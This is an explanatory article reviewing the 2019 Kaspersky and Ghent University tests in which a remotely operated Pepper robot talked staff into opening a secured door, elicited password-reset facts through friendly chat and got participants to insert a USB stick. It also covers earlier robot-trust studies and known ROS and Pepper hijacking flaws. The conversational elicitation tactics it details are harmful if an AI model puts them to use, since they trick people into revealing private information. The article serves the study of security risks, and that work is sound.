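# The 2019 Kaspersky and Ghent University experiment on social robots and sensitive information

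## What was known about trust in robots before 2019

In 2019 the security company Kaspersky and robotics researchers at Ghent University in Belgium tested whether a humanoid robot could get people to open a secured door, reveal personal details or take unsafe actions. Kaspersky announced the results on 14 October in *Social exposure* (2019). The Ghent team published a three-page account the following March, *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020). The tests were small, and the Ghent team based its conclusion partly on earlier experiments by other groups.

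A social robot is a robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture and other human-like signals, such as a humanoid that turns its face toward the person it is about to address. In information security, social engineering means manipulating people, rather than machines, into giving access or information they should withhold. *Robot Social Engineering* (Postnikoff, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, gives the example of a Canadian brewery whose staff wired about $2.1 million to the wrong account in 2019 because someone posing as a creditor's employee asked them to.

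Tailgating means entering a secured area behind an authorised person, as when an intruder with an armful of boxes waits for an employee to open the door and then walks in too. Some writers use the word only for entry without the employee's consent and call entry with consent piggybacking, but here tailgating covers both. In Wizard-of-Oz control, a hidden person operates a robot that may seem to act by itself. The technique is older than social robots. In the first paper on it, from 1984, an experimenter secretly intercepted people's messages to a computer program and supplied the answers.

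The last term is overtrust, which *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) defines as an unfounded belief that a robot will not deceive or carry risk. Its example is a 2016 experiment in which Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire, with smoke and alarms, and had a robot lead people out. All 26 participants followed the robot, even those it had earlier led along an obviously roundabout route. Several said afterwards that the robot had looked official because it had a lit sign marking it as an emergency guide.

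### Why people respond to robots socially

The usual explanation starts with Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in a 1996 book that people apply the same social rules to computers and other media as to each other, automatically and regardless of expertise. They called this the "media equation". The evidence came from ordinary social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which users rated a computer more kindly when they entered the rating on that computer than on a different one, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. Users also applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices.

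Designers of social robots deliberately use this tendency. Besides speech and gesture, Wolfert and colleagues point to "neotenous" (childlike) features such as large eyes and wide faces, which project a certain innocence. Small changes in behaviour may also matter. The Ghent professor Tony Belpaeme, a co-author of the 2020 paper, reports in his lecture slides *Ethical/Social Responsibility Issues in Social Robots* that a robot collecting for charity took in £34.98 when it made eye contact at the right moments and £26.43 when it avoided eye contact.

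If a robot can draw out politeness and generosity, an attacker might use it to draw out other things. In *Robot Social Engineering*, Postnikoff and Goldberg (2018) pointed out that roboticists had already built machines that could persuade, command obedience and lie, and that human con artists use the same skills. They concluded that attacks combining the two were already possible and that defences were needed. Postnikoff's later thesis defines robot social engineering as social engineering that a social robot performs. The definition includes robots under a person's control, so Wizard-of-Oz experiments count.

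A robot differs from a human con artist in two ways that affect the risk. Someone who seizes control of a familiar robot also takes over the relationship people have with it, and this can happen without any visible change. A robot also needs cameras and microphones to hold a conversation, so talking to one involves being recorded. People are poor at guessing what a robot can sense. In one experiment that Postnikoff cites, most participants were surprised to learn that a robot they had watched on video could see behind its back. These are only possible risks, but by 2018 a few experiments had tested whether people actually yield to robots.

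### Getting through a locked door

The earlier experiment most similar to the Ghent door test took place at two Harvard dormitories on evenings in March 2016. Booth and colleagues placed a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot that was not very humanlike, beside a door that opened only with a resident's swipe card. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its lines from a short script. As people approached, it said "Hello! Would you let me in?" in a synthetic, male-sounding voice and, if they walked on, "Please!" The door closed too quickly for the robot to enter alone, so someone had to hold it open or press the wheelchair button. Signs at each entrance warned against letting strangers in, and students had received an email about tailgating thieves less than a week before.

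The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions. In the first, the robot stood inside and asked to get out. In the second, it stood outside and asked to get in. In the third, it also asked to get in, but it carried a transparent box of cookies on top and the branding of "Robot Grub", a fictional delivery company with a website made by the team. The 72 trials involved 108 participants, 47 alone and the rest in 25 groups of two to five.

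| What the robot did | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asked to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| "Robot Grub", asked to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Two differences were statistically significant. Groups helped the plain robot enter far more often than individuals did (71% against 19%, p = 0.024), and the delivery disguise raised the rate among individuals from 19% to 76% (p = 0.001). Participants who met the plain robot tended to call the situation "weird" and said they could not work out the robot's purpose. When the robot carried cookies, nobody gave that as a reason for helping or refusing. The disguise therefore seems to have worked mainly by giving the robot a visible purpose, as a clipboard or a toolbox does for a human intruder.

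The exit condition tested whether people considered security at all. If they did, they should have been more willing to help the robot leave than enter. Individuals helped it leave twice as often as enter, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18), and Booth and colleagues concluded that people were "as likely" to help in either direction. That conclusion is too strong because, with 10 people in one condition and 16 in the other, they could easily have missed a real difference.

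The most widely reported finding concerned bombs. In 15 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be one, and in 13 of those the participants still helped it (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups). Where nobody mentioned a bomb, participants helped in 29 of 57 trials. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The researchers saw no sign that people were joking. They suggested diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, since each person in a building with guards and staff may assume that someone else will deal with the problem. Another possible explanation is that some participants thought of a bomb only after they had let the robot through, because the count combines remarks made at the door with answers to a later interview question about "concerns or hesitations".

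A more general problem is that these numbers may reflect motives other than trust. Booth and colleagues defined every successful entry as overtrust, but one woman said she let the robot in solely to share the video on Snapchat, and they acknowledge that others may have found it rude to refuse. Neither motive requires believing that the robot is honest. Still, people who reported more trust in autonomous systems helped more often (a correlation of 0.38), so trust probably played some part. Whether participants thought the robot was acting on its own or under remote control made no measurable difference to whether they helped, which has some relevance to later Wizard-of-Oz tests.

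The researchers acknowledged that they had tested a modest number of students, only in dormitories, and with one model of robot, whose appearance they expected to matter a great deal. They also noted that the novelty of the encounter may have encouraged people to cooperate. They wondered whether a robot could do the same in a high-security setting such as an airport.

They also lacked a human comparison, because as far as they knew, no published research measured how often a person gets into a dormitory by asking. The best they could offer was a 1999 government test in which undercover agents followed American airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, or 95%. Other tests from the period gave lower figures. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported in *Aviation Security* (2000) that its testers had reached secure areas in 68% of all their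 tests at eight major airports, while Federal Aviation Administration testers went unchallenged 31% of the time at 83 airports in early 2000, after months of closer oversight. Airport staff and Harvard students are hardly comparable, and the methods differed. But people often hold doors for other people, so a robot getting in three times out of four does not show that robots have any special power over people.

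### Personal questions, a wager and odd requests

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) tried a whole confidence trick using iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot from the Italian Institute of Technology. They modelled it on the stages that the former hacker Kevin Mitnick had described: research the target, build trust and rapport, then exploit them. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, contains the full results.

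The 61 participants, all Italian and on average 31 years old, came expecting a treasure hunt in which they would win €7.50 if they found five hidden eggs in 20 minutes. Nobody had told them that iCub, the robot in the room, would talk to them first. During three to five minutes of small talk, with an experimenter controlling the timing, iCub asked about their date and place of birth, their boss's name, their siblings, partner and pets, and their Facebook username. Most of these questions came from research on the personal facts that services use to check identity when someone loses a password. Of the participants, 92% answered every question, including those who scored low on a questionnaire about susceptibility to social engineering.

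During the hunt, iCub worked autonomously and gave hints on request, which were always correct. At least 93% of participants followed its pointing on each egg. They also relied on it more as the game got harder. After failing to find the first egg where the robot had pointed, between 30% and 71% (depending on how they later fared) asked for another hint instead of searching elsewhere. By the fifth egg, everyone in that situation asked for another hint.

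Then came the exploitation. To the 37 people who had found all five eggs, iCub revealed a sixth and proposed a wager: find it and double the prize, or fail and lose everything. "I think you should give it a try!" it added. All 37 took the bet, including the most risk-averse among them, and 21 lost. Asked later whether the robot had influenced them, 62% said yes and 24% said no. (Everyone in fact went home with €15.)

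It is hard to say how much the robot itself contributed to this, because no comparison group got the same questions and offer from a person or a screen. Aroyo concedes that the stake was low and the game fun, and that a laboratory with a signed consent form may have made people feel safe. Participants rated the questions as barely intrusive, at 2.4 on a scale up to 7, and said they would have told a person the same things. The evidence that they answered honestly is also self-reported. The experiment does show that a friendly robot can collect such facts in a few minutes without arousing suspicion. iCub's childlike design may have helped. Participants estimated its age at between 11 and 12 on average, and its likeability rose most among those who had gambled and lost, perhaps because they felt sorry for a child whose game had gone wrong.

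Earlier work had also shown that people would do what a robot asked even when the requests looked wrong. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues that Postnikoff recounts, 40 people each visited what they took to be a friend's house, where the friend's robot asked them for odd favours. All 40 logged into the friend's laptop with a password that the robot supplied, 36 threw away a stack of the friend's letters, and 27 poured orange juice on a plant. They complied about as often when the robot had just malfunctioned. Some of their reasons had little to do with the robot, such as assuming that its owner had authorised the requests. A robot in somebody's house or in an experiment has some of the authority of its owner or the researcher, so researchers have to separate that authority from the robot's own to learn which one people obeyed.

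### Children conformed, adults did not

A careful experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, including Belpaeme, produced contrary evidence. They repeated Solomon Asch's 1950s study of peer pressure, in which people say aloud which of three lines matches a fourth after everyone else in the room has given the same wrong answer. The right answer is obvious, so an error that matches the group's suggests a wish not to stand out. Vollmer and colleagues replaced Asch's human accomplices with three Nao robots, humanoids 58 cm tall. Each participant judged 18 sets of lines, and the robots gave wrong answers on 12 of them.

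The 60 adults worked alone, with three human accomplices or with the three robots, 20 in each condition. Their accuracy fell sharply on the 12 critical trials when they worked with the human accomplices, but the robots had no detectable effect (p = 0.48). Among 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 worked alone and 22 with the robots. The children's accuracy dropped when the robots were wrong (p = 0.002) but not when they were right, which rules out distraction as the cause. Of the wrong answers children gave on critical trials with the robots, 74% matched the robots' answers. The researchers could not arrange a group of child accomplices, so it is unknown whether other children would have influenced them more.

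This finding did not fit well with the media equation, which predicts an automatic response at any age. Vollmer and colleagues proposed refining the theory to say that adults may treat machines socially in some tasks but still be able to resist the urge to conform.

The study did not settle what adults would do when a robot asked them for something. The researchers suspected that adults might not see small robots as peers and that adult-sized ones could do better. Twenty people per condition is enough to detect a fairly large effect but may miss a modest one. The biggest gap, which I think is decisive for security purposes, is that people can see at once when a robot is wrong about a line on a screen, but they cannot check its claim to have a delivery to make in the same way.

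Results on less clear-cut questions were mixed. Postnikoff describes a 2018 card game with no right answer in which participants switched to the choice of three robots 29% of the time. An earlier study with four Nao robots had found that adults ignored the robots when judging lines, whether or not the lines were ambiguous.

Wolfert and colleagues then tested whether adults would yield to a single robot, replacing the line-judging task with requests that could cause harm.

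## The three tests in Ghent and their results

Wolfert and colleagues used Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics, in all three tests. A hidden operator drove it with a game controller, through a web interface built around the robot's own software, NaoQi. The operator also spoke for Pepper in every conversation, in a voice that the system altered and streamed through the robot.

This was ordinary practice. In *Social robots*, a later set of lecture slides, Belpaeme writes that half of all studies of human-robot interaction use Wizard-of-Oz control, and calls it useful for quick, cheap work or as a stand-in for technology that performs badly. In *There is method to the madness*, a podcast episode on research methods, he told Bartneck (2020) about making a television programme in which a robot therapist interviewed people. His team first tried to build software that could hold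 the interviews, and failed. Then somebody typed the answers, which was too slow for television, so they hired a voice actor who could sound like a robot. The programme never revealed this. Viewers later asked him where they could get the robot, some of them for a suicidal son or daughter, and he had to tell them that it did not exist.

The researchers in Ghent assumed that an attacker had already taken control of Pepper and tested what that attacker could do next. Nobody hacked the robot there either. They had some grounds for the assumption, since Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa had reported in 2017 that a hacker could make NaoQi stream video from the robot's cameras. Kaspersky's companion article on Securelist, *A glimpse into the present state of security in robotics*, deals mainly with a different system, ROS (Robot Operating System), which is widely used open-source software for building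 robots.

The set-up is a fair model of a hijacking, because a real attacker could also talk through the robot. It shows little about what a robot could do without a person, because a person supplied all the wit and timing in these tests. The altered human voice may also have affected the results. In the Harvard dormitory experiment, where the robot's voice was synthetic, Booth and colleagues found that 23 of the 38 participants who thought somebody was controlling the robot spoke to it, compared with 16 of the 49 who thought it was autonomous (p = 0.016). Wolfert and colleagues do not report whether their own participants thought somebody was controlling the robot.

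### The secured door

The door test took place in a building in the centre of Ghent. The public can use the three lower floors, which include a library. A technology incubator and a microelectronics research institute occupy the top floor. Staff enter the secured area by tapping a personal badge on a reader. They had strict instructions to let nobody else in, and Belpaeme adds that they were trained to challenge anyone who tried to enter without the right credentials.

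The researchers placed Pepper, with its normal appearance, near the secured entrance, where it asked passers-by to hold the door open. Of 20 people, eight let it in, eight ignored it, and only four challenged it and refused, as the training required.

The eight people who ignored the robot are hard to classify. They did not let it in, so the attacker would count them as failures, but someone who walks past a talking robot may not have made any decision about security. Of the 12 people who responded to Pepper, eight let it through, which is 67%, compared with 40% when those who ignored it are included. Either figure is defensible, as long as readers don't take the 40% to mean that the other 60% stopped an intruder.

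Later the researchers gave Pepper a pizza box from a well-known chain and placed the robot in front of the entrance around lunchtime. It got in every time, in about a dozen encounters. The box gave the robot an obvious reason to be there, much as the cookies had at Harvard. It also occupied the robot's hands, so holding the door became a normal courtesy.

Besides the new disguise, the second round came later in the study and at a time of day when people expect food. It took place in the same building, so some staff may already have met Pepper or heard about it from colleagues, and people more readily admit a robot that did no harm last time. Booth and colleagues excluded about ten people who had heard of their experiment, and moved it to another dormitory as word spread. Wolfert and colleagues mention no such precautions.

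Staff may also have known whose robot it was. Three of the five authors worked at a Ghent University laboratory affiliated with imec, a Belgian microelectronics research institute. The paper does not name the institute on the top floor, but if it was imec, some of the people at the door were colleagues of the researchers. Letting in a robot that probably belongs to the lab upstairs still breaks the rules, but it is less alarming than letting in a stranger's robot.

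The results also mix groups with individuals. Wolfert and colleagues observed that larger groups were more likely to let the robot in, but they give no separate counts, and their main result refers both to "encounters" and to 20 "people". It is unclear whether three colleagues arriving together, one of whom held the door, would count as one success or three. Wolfert and colleagues attribute the group effect to diffusion of responsibility and write that Booth and colleagues observed the same thing. Booth's team at Harvard did find that groups helped more often, but they suggested groupthink as the reason and offered diffusion of responsibility only for the participants who had mentioned a bomb.

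### The conversation

Five people took part in the conversation test. The researchers told them they would be evaluating how well the robot could converse in Dutch. After an introduction, the researcher claimed to have other commitments and left the participant alone with Pepper, and the operator then began to chat. Participants spent 15 minutes alone with the robot, according to Cyware's *Researchers Analyze the Potential Security Risks in Social Robots*, a news summary of the full report that Kaspersky released.

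The operator asked for information used to reset passwords, as iCub had in the treasure hunt. Kaspersky lists date of birth, make of first car and favourite colour as examples. The operator obtained about one item a minute from all but one of the five participants. None of the accounts explains the exception, who may have been suspicious or just not talkative.

Wolfert and colleagues print one conversation, which they call typical. Pepper asks how the participant travelled there and whether they drove. The participant says they cycled. Pepper says it would love to cycle but has wheels instead of legs and needs someone to take it by car, then asks whether the participant has one. The participant has an old Renault Clio. Pepper asks whether it was their first car, and the participant says the first was a Ford Escort, a present for their 18th birthday in 1983. Pepper says the Escort was popular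 then and guesses that the participant must be 53 or 54. The participant says 53 and gives a full date of birth. Finally, Pepper mentions the participant's local accent and asks whether they were born in the area. The participant names the place, which the paper leaves blank.

In this exchange, the participant revealed their first car, date of birth and place of birth, all of which are standard password-reset facts. They also revealed their current car and how they had travelled that day. The operator used the techniques of a skilled human interviewer. Pepper never asked for the date of birth. The operator estimated the participant's age from the story about the car and offered it as a guess, and the participant corrected it with more detail than anyone had requested. The joke about legs similarly made a question about car ownership sound like it was about the robot's own transport problem.

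The printed date, 5 December 1985, is probably a misprint for 1965. A person born in 1985 would have been 33 in the autumn of 2019, not 53, and could not have turned 18 in 1983, while 1965 fits every detail, including the robot's guess. The method also has a gap, because Wolfert and colleagues do not say that they checked any of the answers, and a participant who invented a birthday would have added to the total just like one who told the truth.

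The sample also looks faster than the average. Its roughly 150 English words take about a minute to say aloud and yield three items instead of one. Since the participants had come to test the robot's Dutch, the printed version is presumably a translation, and the authors may have shortened it.

The cover story probably led participants to reveal more. They had agreed to evaluate the robot's conversation, so they had to talk to it, and refusing to answer would have spoiled the task. Someone chatting with a robot in a hotel lobby would have no such obligation. For support, the authors cite a 2011 study in which children aged four to six readily shared a secret with a robot after being told to keep it. That is weak evidence about adults, especially since children conformed to robots in the line-judging experiment and adults did not. The iCub treasure hunt, with 61 adults, is much closer to the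 Ghent test and produced a similar result.

### The chores

For the chores test, the researchers recruited four people in a public library and told them that the robot would help people train for a job as office cleaners. Cyware describes Pepper as a supervisor. Pepper gave each participant a list of chores. Most were harmless, but two carried a security risk. One was to insert a stray USB stick into a computer, which could infect a real office computer with malware. The other was to open a sealed envelope and show the contents to the robot, whose cameras could pass them to an attacker.

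All four inserted the USB stick, and three opened the envelope. Wolfert and colleagues caution that there were few participants and that they cannot attribute the behaviour entirely to the robot, because it may have acted as a proxy for the experimenter's authority. Some people who met Salem's robot had likewise assumed that its owner approved of the odd requests.

The same objection applies to the conversation test, where a researcher also introduced the robot and set the task, although the authors do not raise it there. The objection is weaker for the door test, which makes that test the most informative of the three. Nobody had recruited the staff or asked them to cooperate, and cooperating went against their employer's instructions.

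The participants were also only pretending to be trainee cleaners, and neither the computer nor the letter was theirs. Plugging a USB stick into a laptop that a researcher has set out for that purpose risks very little. Some may have noticed the danger and decided it was not their problem.

### What samples this small can support

The three tests recorded about 41 encounters and participants in total, somewhat fewer than the "around 50" Kaspersky gave. Neither Kaspersky nor the Ghent paper gave margins of error for the percentages, but the counts are enough to calculate them. The table gives exact 95% intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with each result.

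| Result | Count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let plain Pepper in | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| Let Pepper in with a pizza box | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Gave personal information | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| Inserted the USB stick | 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| Opened the envelope | 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |

For the pizza box, if the true chance of getting in were *p* each time, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be *p*¹². That equals 2.5% when *p* is about 0.74, so an unbroken run would be very unlikely at any lower rate. For the plain robot, eight or more successes in 20 would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 19%, and eight or fewer would be equally rare if it were 64%.

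The conversation test involved only five people, so its result is consistent with a trick that works on three people in ten or on nearly everyone. The chores test is no more precise. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they account only for chance and treat every encounter as independent, when encounters with members of the same group are not. They also assume the counts are exact, though the "dozen" pizza deliveries may be a round number.

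The difference between the plain robot (8 of 20) and the disguised one (12 of 12) is better supported. If the disguise and the other changes that came with it had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about six times in 10,000 (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0006). Something other than chance almost certainly contributed to the gap, but the test does not show whether it was the pizza, the hour or staff getting used to the robot.

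Wolfert and colleagues called their work a proof of concept study, meaning a small study that tries to show that something can happen, not how often it happens. Eight open doors are enough for that, and so is one participant who gives a robot their date of birth. Their conclusion that the studies, together with the existing literature, demonstrate that "trust in social robots is real" is harder to support, because the tests recorded compliance, which can have other motives, as it did at Harvard. They report no interviews that would separate those motives from trust.

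### No person and no screen for comparison

None of the tests included a condition without the robot. At the door, a human stranger could have asked the same staff for the same favour, first empty-handed and then with a pizza. Without that comparison, it is impossible to say whether being a robot helped or hurt. Without a pizza, Pepper failed to get in 12 times out of 20. A friendly person with a plausible excuse might have done better, as undercover agents did at American airports in 1999. With the pizza, the robot got in every time, so a human courier could at best have equalled it.

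For comparison, a person or a tablet could have asked the same questions in the conversation test, under the same cover story. If people told a tablet what their first car was just as readily, the risk would come from harmless-looking questions, whether or not a robot asks them. In the USB stick test, the comparison could have been a printed list of chores. If four people had followed the list as obediently as they followed Pepper, the result would have been about how people follow instructions in experiments, not about robots.

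Such omissions were common in the field. Bartneck complained in the podcast that researchers hardly ever compare a robot with a human. Belpaeme agreed and gave two reasons. The comparison makes researchers uneasy because it suggests that the robot is ready to replace people, and they already know that the person will do better. If he is right about the second reason, a human con artist would also outperform Pepper, and a criminal would need some other reason to use a robot, such as avoiding arrest at the scene.

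Belpaeme also gave Bartneck an example of why researchers need a comparison condition to see when a robot has no effect. When Belpaeme's group first got a Pepper, they took it to a library to repeat some textbook findings on how the presence of others affects performance. They expected an easy success, but the robot made no difference, even after they changed the task twice. He suspected that people had felt watched in every condition, by the researchers if not by the robot. In another case, a Yale team had found that people solved puzzles faster with a robot's hints and encouragement than with the same help from a screen. Belpaeme's group at Plymouth repeated the study with more varied participants and did not find the effect.

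The tests also did not examine people's trust in a robot they already know, which is what makes a hijacking worrying. The paper's premise is that an attacker takes over such a robot. The participants in the conversation and chores tests had only just met Pepper, and the pizza robot was an impostor from the start. Belpaeme warned in the podcast that most studies measure the first 20 or 30 minutes, while the robot is still a novelty. People might trust a familiar robot more, or they might be more likely to notice when it makes an odd request.

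### How the door results compare with Harvard's

The Ghent researchers did not assign people at random to the plain or the disguised robot, so the time of day or the order of the rounds could explain the difference. Booth and colleagues assigned participants at random and ran every version in the evening. Adding their individuals and groups together allows a rough comparison.

| Robot asking to enter | Ghent | Harvard |
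|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 of 20 (40%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| With a food delivery disguise | 12 of 12 (100%) | 24 of 31 (77%) |

The rates for the plain robots are almost identical. The disguised Pepper did better than Harvard's cookie carrier, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Both teams saw a large rise in the rate once the robot carried food. The Harvard result therefore makes it more likely that the pizza box caused at least part of the improvement in Ghent, though the Ghent test could not establish this alone.

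The near-match between 40% and 43% deserves less weight. Harvard's 43% combines 19% for 16 individuals and 71% for 14 groups, so it depends on that mix. The mix in Ghent is unknown. If most of the 20 people there were alone, Pepper did about twice as well as the Harvard robot. If most were in groups, it did considerably worse. The robots also differed, since Pepper was a humanoid with a live human voice and the Harvard robot was a low wheeled platform with a synthetic one. Unlike the people in the Harvard study, the Ghent staff had training and an employer to answer to.

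## What Kaspersky concluded and how the press reported it

Alongside its press release of 14 October 2019, Kaspersky published a companion article and the full report on Securelist, its research site. The company argues that attackers can take control of social robots and then exploit the trust people place in the robots. The Ghent tests examined only whether that trust can be exploited, so the claim that attackers can take control depends on research by others.

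### How easily an attacker could take over a robot

Securelist based the first step on ROS, which the robotics company Willow Garage introduced in 2007. A robot that uses ROS runs many small programs called nodes. One node might publish camera pictures, while another waits for commands to the wheels. A central program, the master, keeps a directory of which node publishes what. A node that needs the camera pictures uses this directory to find the node that publishes them, then connects to it directly.

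According to Securelist, the master in the first version of ROS does not check the identity of machines that contact it, so any machine that can reach it over the network can read the robot's data, change its settings or send it commands. This is dangerous on a network that strangers can join, though it may be tolerable on a laboratory's closed network. A second version fixed some of these problems, but in 2019 most researchers still found the first one good enough.

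Securelist cited *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, by DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), as evidence that people leave such robots open to strangers. Between December 2017 and January 2018, the Brown University team scanned about 3.7 billion public internet addresses three times for machines that responded like a ROS master. To avoid making a robot move, they asked each machine for little more than the names of its data streams and settings, and inferred from those what was probably connected to it.

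| What the machine appeared to be | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with sensors and moving parts | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Simulation | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| Sensors only | 24 | 28 | 18 |
| ROS with nothing else running | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| Other or unclear | 27 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 144 | 122 | 102 |

Securelist's statements that over 100 machines were exposed and that only some of them appeared to be real robots are therefore correct. Between 11% and 13% of the machines in each scan appeared to be real robots. More than 70% of the machines were at universities or research institutions, and many of the robots were online for only hours or days. The most common model was the TurtleBot, which Booth's team had used at the Harvard dormitories.

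DeMarinis and colleagues also found two of their own robots, including a drone, that they had never meant to put online. With the owners' consent, they took over a robot at an American university, viewed its camera images and moved it. That demonstration is better evidence of the danger than the counts, which rest on names alone. The researchers saw no sign that anyone else was searching for robots this way, but they had set up only one machine to detect such searches.

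None of this applies directly to Pepper, which runs NaoQi. *Adding Salt to Pepper* (Giaretta, De Donno and Dragoni, 2018) points out that extra software allows ROS to control a Pepper, but that the robot does not need ROS. Securelist's article does not mention Pepper. Evidence that someone could hijack the robot used in Ghent has to come from research on Pepper itself, and by 2018 that evidence was fairly strong.

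Cerrudo and Apa worked for IOActive, a security company in Seattle. Besides the video streaming that the Ghent paper mentions, they found that attackers could make Pepper and the smaller Nao record sound and send it to an outside server. According to Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017), IOActive contacted the manufacturers in January 2017 and published the technical details in August. SoftBank had told IOActive that it planned to fix the flaws, but by August it had released no fixes.

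Giaretta and colleagues then examined two Peppers that universities had received for research. They stole a user's login, which the robot sent without encryption, gained full control of its computer and copied data from it. They also found that an attacker could move the robot and use it to spy on people without logging in, and that the robot did nothing to slow repeated password guesses. They cautioned that the results might not hold for every Pepper on the market. Neither Securelist's article nor the Ghent paper mentions this assessment, although it is far more informative than the ROS research about whether an attacker could do what the Ghent operator did.

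An attacker would still have to reach the robot. Stealing the login, for example, meant intercepting traffic on the robot's own network. An outsider would find that harder on a company's well-guarded network than in a hotel or airport where the robot uses the open Wi-Fi. Pepper robots were already working in such places, and Lufthansa began testing one in a Munich airport terminal in February 2018.

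Kaspersky said in its release that most robotic systems were still at the academic research stage and that it was "too early to discuss how to incorporate cybersecurity measures". That fits poorly with *Can social robots help us live better lives?* (2019), an article published ten weeks later in the company's own magazine, which put the number of Pepper robots already in use at 15,000, in jobs such as checking in hotel guests and taking restaurant orders.

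### What Galov, Belpaeme and Emm claimed

In the release, the Kaspersky researcher Dmitry Galov said that his team had examined the software used to develop robots and found that designers "make a conscious decision to exclude security mechanisms" and concentrate on comfort and efficiency instead. The first half of this finding closely follows a sentence by DeMarinis and colleagues, who wrote that the designers of ROS had left security out because they had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. Securelist repeated that sentence almost word for word and added comfort and efficiency as a further reason. Galov kept only the added reason and spoke of designers in general. His version suggests a different remedy, because designers who knowingly put convenience first may need rules rather than the specialist help needed by those who lack expertise.

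Galov also said the results showed that developers should not forget about security once the research stage is over. The advice is sensible, but nobody in Ghent attacked the robot's software, so the tests could not show whether it was secure. At most, they could show that a successful attack would have worse consequences than a leaked video stream. In the magazine article, Galov added that manufacturers become responsible for protecting their customers when a prototype goes on sale.

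Belpaeme's main claim in the release was that trust in social robots is real and can be used to persuade people. He attributed this to the scientific literature, then added that, in general, more human-like robots are more persuasive. The Ghent tests did not examine this, since they used a single model of robot and the only reported change to its appearance was a pizza box. A proper test would compare robots of different designs making the same request at the same door.

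The earlier experiments gave the idea little clear support. Harvard's low wheeled robot got in about as often as Pepper when neither carried food, though the settings differed too much for a firm comparison. In the line-judging study that Belpaeme co-wrote, three small humanoids had no detectable effect on adults.

David Emm, a British security researcher at Kaspersky, made a third argument when he spoke about the study in *Los robots pueden ser una seria amenaza a la ciberseguridad* ("Robots could be a serious threat to cybersecurity"), an article on the Ecuadorian news site Primicias. He was concerned about the home, where he said people drop their guard and tell smart devices things they probably would not write on a paper form or post on a social network. He expected the problem to grow once household assistants are humanoids that people come to regard as friends.

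This threat is partly different because, as Emm pointed out, a developer can design such a machine to collect personal information from the start, so nobody needs to hijack it. He said this already happens with smart speakers. The Ghent tests took place outside the home, with a robot the participants did not own, and no one filled in a paper form for comparison. Emm's claim may well be true, but it needs other evidence.

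Emm was also the most careful of the three about what researchers knew. He said it would take much more research to establish that people trust robots more than they trust other people. But he thought existing studies showed a significant level of trust, probably enough for future attackers to think it worth looking for weaknesses. This is easier to defend than a claim that robots are especially persuasive, because a robot can be useful to a criminal even if a human con artist would do better.

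### How the release differs from the paper

| | Kaspersky's release | Ghent paper |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | "Around 50" | About 41, adding up the tests |
| Robot | "A specific social robot" | Pepper |
| Who spoke for it | No information | A hidden operator |
| Door, plain robot | 40% let it in | 40% let it in, 40% ignored it, four people refused |
| Door, pizza box | Staff "readily accepted" it | 100% over about a dozen encounters |
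| Conversation | All but one gave information | Five participants |
| Chores | No description | Four participants |
| Funding | No information | A Flemish research fund |

The two totals may be consistent. Some of the encounters at the door involved groups, so the dozen pizza deliveries could easily have included more than a dozen people, and the true total might be close to 50. The release gives no breakdown that would confirm this or rule it out.

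A bigger problem is that the only participant count in the release is the total. A reader who sees "around 50 participants" and then learns that the robot got personal information from "all but one participant" could reasonably think that 49 people gave away their dates of birth, when the actual number was four out of five.

The release also doesn't mention that a hidden operator was speaking through the robot during the tests. Kaspersky described a robot "designed and programmed to interact with people" through speech and other human-like signals, and asked readers to assume that an attacker had taken control of it. Readers could easily have concluded that software alone had drawn the answers out of people, which would have been a much more surprising result in 2019.

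The release describes only two case studies and leaves out the chores test. It alludes to the test twice, when the opening refers to robots persuading people "to take unsafe actions" and when Belpaeme mentions "three case studies". The magazine article also describes two. The release makes a weaker claim about the pizza box than the paper does. It says that staff readily accepted the robot as a delivery person and seemed less inclined to question it, but not that everyone had let it in.

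Kaspersky presented the work as a joint project with Ghent University, but Wolfert and colleagues do not mention Kaspersky in their paper. They thank FWO, the Flemish research fund, for its support, and none of the five authors lists the company as an employer. Readers cannot learn from either document who designed the tests or whether Kaspersky paid for any part of them.

Kaspersky also called the social influence of robots "a new and unexpected dimension of risk", but it was neither new nor unexpected to people in the field. Postnikoff and Goldberg had described robot social engineering the year before, and the Ghent paper cites them in its first sentence. It also cites the Harvard door experiment and the iCub treasure hunt. The Ghent tests combined these ideas on one commercial robot, which is reasonable for a small study.

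### Press coverage

Verdict, a British technology news site, covered the study on the day of the release. Its article was about "heists", a word Kaspersky had not used, and compared the door test to something out of *Ocean's Eleven*. The framing has some basis, since criminals try to enter offices to reach the computer networks inside, and so do the security testers companies hire to imitate them.

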